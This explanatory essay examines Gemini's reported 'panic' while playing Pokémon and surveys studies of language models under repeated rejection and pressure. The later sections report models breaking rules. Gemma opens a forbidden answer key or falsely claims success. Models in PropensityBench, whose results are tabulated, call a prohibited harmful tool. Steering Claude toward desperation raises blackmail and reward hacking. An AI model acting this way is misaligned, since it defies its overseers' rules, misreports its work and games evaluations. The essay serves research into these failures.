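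PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*, by the hardware writer Jess Kinghorn, treated the length of the runs as proof of poor play. People finish the main story in about 26 hours, and Gemini needed hundreds. But Gemini's totals mostly reflect how long it took to make each decision. If each decision in run 2 had taken two and a half seconds instead of about 40, that run would also have taken about 26 hours. Gemini's avoidable defeats by the Champion are better evidence that it played badly.

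Kinghorn also objected to the term "Agent Panic", calling it a "not-so-subtle attempt to humanise the AI". In Kinghorn's view, agents have no emotions and don't really think, and Gemini may simply have been copying patterns from its training data. This is close to the explanation that Gemini imitated how people write under stress. Google had partly addressed the objection by putting "panic" in quotation marks and writing that the model "simulates" it, though the heading does neither. Even if Gemini was only imitating panic, the practical problem remains, because imitation can still lead an agent to navigate a cave without its route planner.

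Kinghorn also doubted that playing games reveals much about what AI can do. Julian Togelius, an associate professor at New York University, disagrees. In NYU's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, he calls games interesting tests because they reflect so much of human thinking. He says a language model's first challenge is to understand what the pixels mean. Zhang's harness largely removed that challenge by turning the screen into text, so trouble reading the screen is unlikely to explain the panic. Still, a single game can't show whether the same agent would behave this way elsewhere.

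### Managing what the agent sees

In *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, Drew Breunig reads the appendix as a lesson in "information control", or choosing what goes into an agent's context. Most of the examples fit this reading, such as the repeated actions in long contexts and the false goals that stayed in Gemini's notes. Breunig also advises developers to build their own tests, because Gemini's high benchmark scores did not reveal its trouble with long game histories.

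Panic fits this reading less well. The goal of finding TEA was false, but the party really was weak, and Gemini needed to know that. A developer could hardly remove that information, but could delete the model's repeated remarks about healing or have the harness add a reminder about the pathfinder whenever health is low. Breunig also writes that the stress "led to worse gameplay", a stronger claim than Google made.

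The passage also offers limited support for a broader warning that agents may drop their best tools just when the stakes rise. A worrying example would be a coding agent that stopped running tests as a deadline approached. Google describes only one tool in one game, though, and the stakes in *Pokémon Blue* were low. A long run of failure could explain the lapse just as well as high stakes could, as with the later agent that stopped creating tools in *Yellow Legacy*.

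### Competence and conduct

Pressure could reduce an agent's competence, so that it reasons or plans badly and misses a route it could have found. It could also change the agent's conduct, so that it breaks a rule, for instance by reading an answer key it was told not to open. Either can happen without the other, since an agent may need to reason well to cheat.

Google's passage describes a lapse in competence, not a broken rule. Most experiments on pressure measure models' conduct or emotional language, so they can't confirm that low health made Gemini reason worse, but they can show whether the processes that might explain its panic occur in other models.

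### How distressed language builds up

In August 2025 some users found Gemini stuck in loops of self-criticism during coding tasks, calling itself a disgrace. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) described this as a bug and reported that Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was working on a fix. One would expect such a loop if each distressed sentence makes another more likely. But calling it a bug does not explain what starts the loop or why the model criticises itself instead of repeating something neutral.

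In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested nine models for such language by giving them number puzzles, many of them impossible, along with factual questions and ordinary requests, and rejecting their answers up to seven times. Another model rated the frustration in 4,000 replies per model on a scale from 0 to 10. More than 70% of the eight-turn conversations scored at least 5 with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a family of models whose weights Google makes public. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became self-critical, but neither it nor Gemini Pro produced incoherent text, as Gemma sometimes did.

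Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Its own words may have added to the frustration, but so may the accumulating rejections. Another of the team's experiments separates the two better. They cut off extremely frustrated replies 200 tokens before the end, paraphrased them and had several models continue. No model consistently recovered, even without new rejections. This supports the idea that Gemini's repeated sentences about healing and escape could have prolonged its panic.

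Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of replies to prefer the calm one over the frustrated one. The share of highly frustrated replies across their tests fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training was much less effective when the model had to continue one of the extremely frustrated replies, and 38% of those continuations still scored at least 5.

The study also complicates the explanation that Gemini imitated stressed people. Before they were trained as assistants, models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families showed broadly similar levels of frustration when continuing partly written replies. Assistant training increased that frustration in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. The models probably learned the pattern from human writing, but the developers' assistant training affected how often it appeared. The researchers could not run this comparison on Gemini because its earlier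 versions are not public.

Earlier distressed text in a model's context is not always enough to keep it distressed. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) also rejected Gemma's answers repeatedly, then asked it an unrelated question about a refrigerator. The frustration in its reply fell to nearly zero, although its earlier outbursts were still in the context. When Gemini was in a cave, the subject did not change, and the harness reported the party's low health before every action.

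In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded which patterns of internal activity went with each one. The same patterns appeared in other situations where the emotion would fit. The researchers found no evidence that lasting internal activity maintains an emotional state in Claude, but the model can look back at emotional passages in its context. If Gemini works similarly, the text in its context probably sustained a panic that lasted many turns. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

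The closest parallel to Gemini's situation with a weak party in a cave is an incident reported in *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025). During development of a test of language models that control a small wheeled robot, the robot's battery ran low and its charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, kept receiving the same instruction to dock. At first it calmly suggested checking the dock. By about the twentieth attempt, it was writing mock error messages about having become conscious, followed by a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking.

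Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The original episode wasn't compared with a run that had a full battery and a broken dock, so the endlessly repeated instruction alone might have caused it. The episode is also weak evidence about competence, since no plan could have made the dock work. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 40% of the time in the benchmark's scored tasks and people 95%, but the robot had enough battery, so those tasks did not test this kind of pressure.

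### Reasoning after repeated rejection

Jhaveri and colleagues tested competence more directly by planting errors in worked solutions to arithmetic problems and checking whether Gemma 3 27B could repair them. The model did no worse after a series of rejections than after neutral turns, which weakens the idea that frustration by itself damages a model's reasoning.

The result does not rule out such damage in Pokémon, where an agent has to plan over many turns and recognise when it needs help. A model could still correct an arithmetic error but fail to call its pathfinder. If the result did apply to Gemini, it would be more likely that the caves were simply hard, or that Gemini had focused on one urgent goal and neglected the others.

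Jhaveri and colleagues also cite the earlier Gemma study as evidence that distress worsens performance, but its main results measured how frustrated the replies sounded, not whether they were correct. The study used puzzles with no solution, so a model could not do worse on them. The calmer, retrained Gemma scored about the same as the original on tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, but those tests did not involve repeated rejection.

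### Rule-breaking under pressure

The evidence on conduct is stronger. Jhaveri and colleagues ran Gemma through 72 new scenarios, three times each, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by falsely claiming success or opening a forbidden answer key. Gemma misbehaved in 49% of cases after seven neutral turns and in 65% after seven rejections. Nearly all the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. Gemma's use of an extra tool after repeated failure is in a sense the opposite of the reported panic, in which Gemini stopped using a tool it had.

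Measurements of Gemma's internal activity predicted whether it would break a rule, but how frustrated it sounded did not. Each increase of one standard deviation in the internal frustration or desperation signal raised the odds of misbehaviour by about 31%. The alarmed language that Twitch viewers took as Gemini's panic may therefore be a poor guide to how the model is about to act.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro along with eleven other models. Each model had a task to complete and two tools, a safe one and a harmful one that its instructions clearly prohibited. The safe tool always returned an error. The model then received increasingly urgent messages, such as warnings about deadlines, financial losses or shrinking resources, for up to twelve more rounds. The score is the share of scenarios in which the model used the prohibited tool at least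 once.

| Model | No pressure messages | Up to 12 pressure messages | Expected from 13 equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score under pressure of all twelve models. But other things changed along with the pressure. A model that continued through every round had thirteen chances to break the rule instead of one, and it saw the safe tool fail repeatedly. The last column gives a rough estimate of the total rate from the extra rounds alone, assuming the chance of breaking the rule is the same in each round. For an initial rate of *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹³. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeds this estimate, but the estimate is too high because a model that refuses once in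 a given scenario will probably refuse there again.

The timing suggests that the messages did affect some models. More than 90% of the prohibited calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after a message. When Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rule, it did so early, after trying the safe tool only 1.5 times on average.

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that the harmful tool was not allowed. The models' most common justification for using it anyway was that they had to complete the task. This fits the explanation that an urgent goal can push other considerations aside, even without fear or alarmed language. It does less to explain why Gemini neglected the pathfinder, because abandoning a broken tool would make sense, but the pathfinder worked.

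The most direct evidence that a state resembling emotion can change a model's behavior comes from work on Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened particular emotion patterns inside the model, a method called steering, and this changed how often it misbehaved. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, strengthening desperation raised the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22% to 72%, and the rate of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) from 5% to 70%.

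Steering can produce a stronger state than a model would reach on its own, so these figures don't show how often ordinary setbacks would have the same effect. When Jhaveri and colleagues steered Gemma towards desperation, its misbehaviour fell by 4 percentage points, about as much as when they steered it in a random direction. They steered it only slightly, so this is weak evidence that desperation plays no part in Gemma's rule-breaking.
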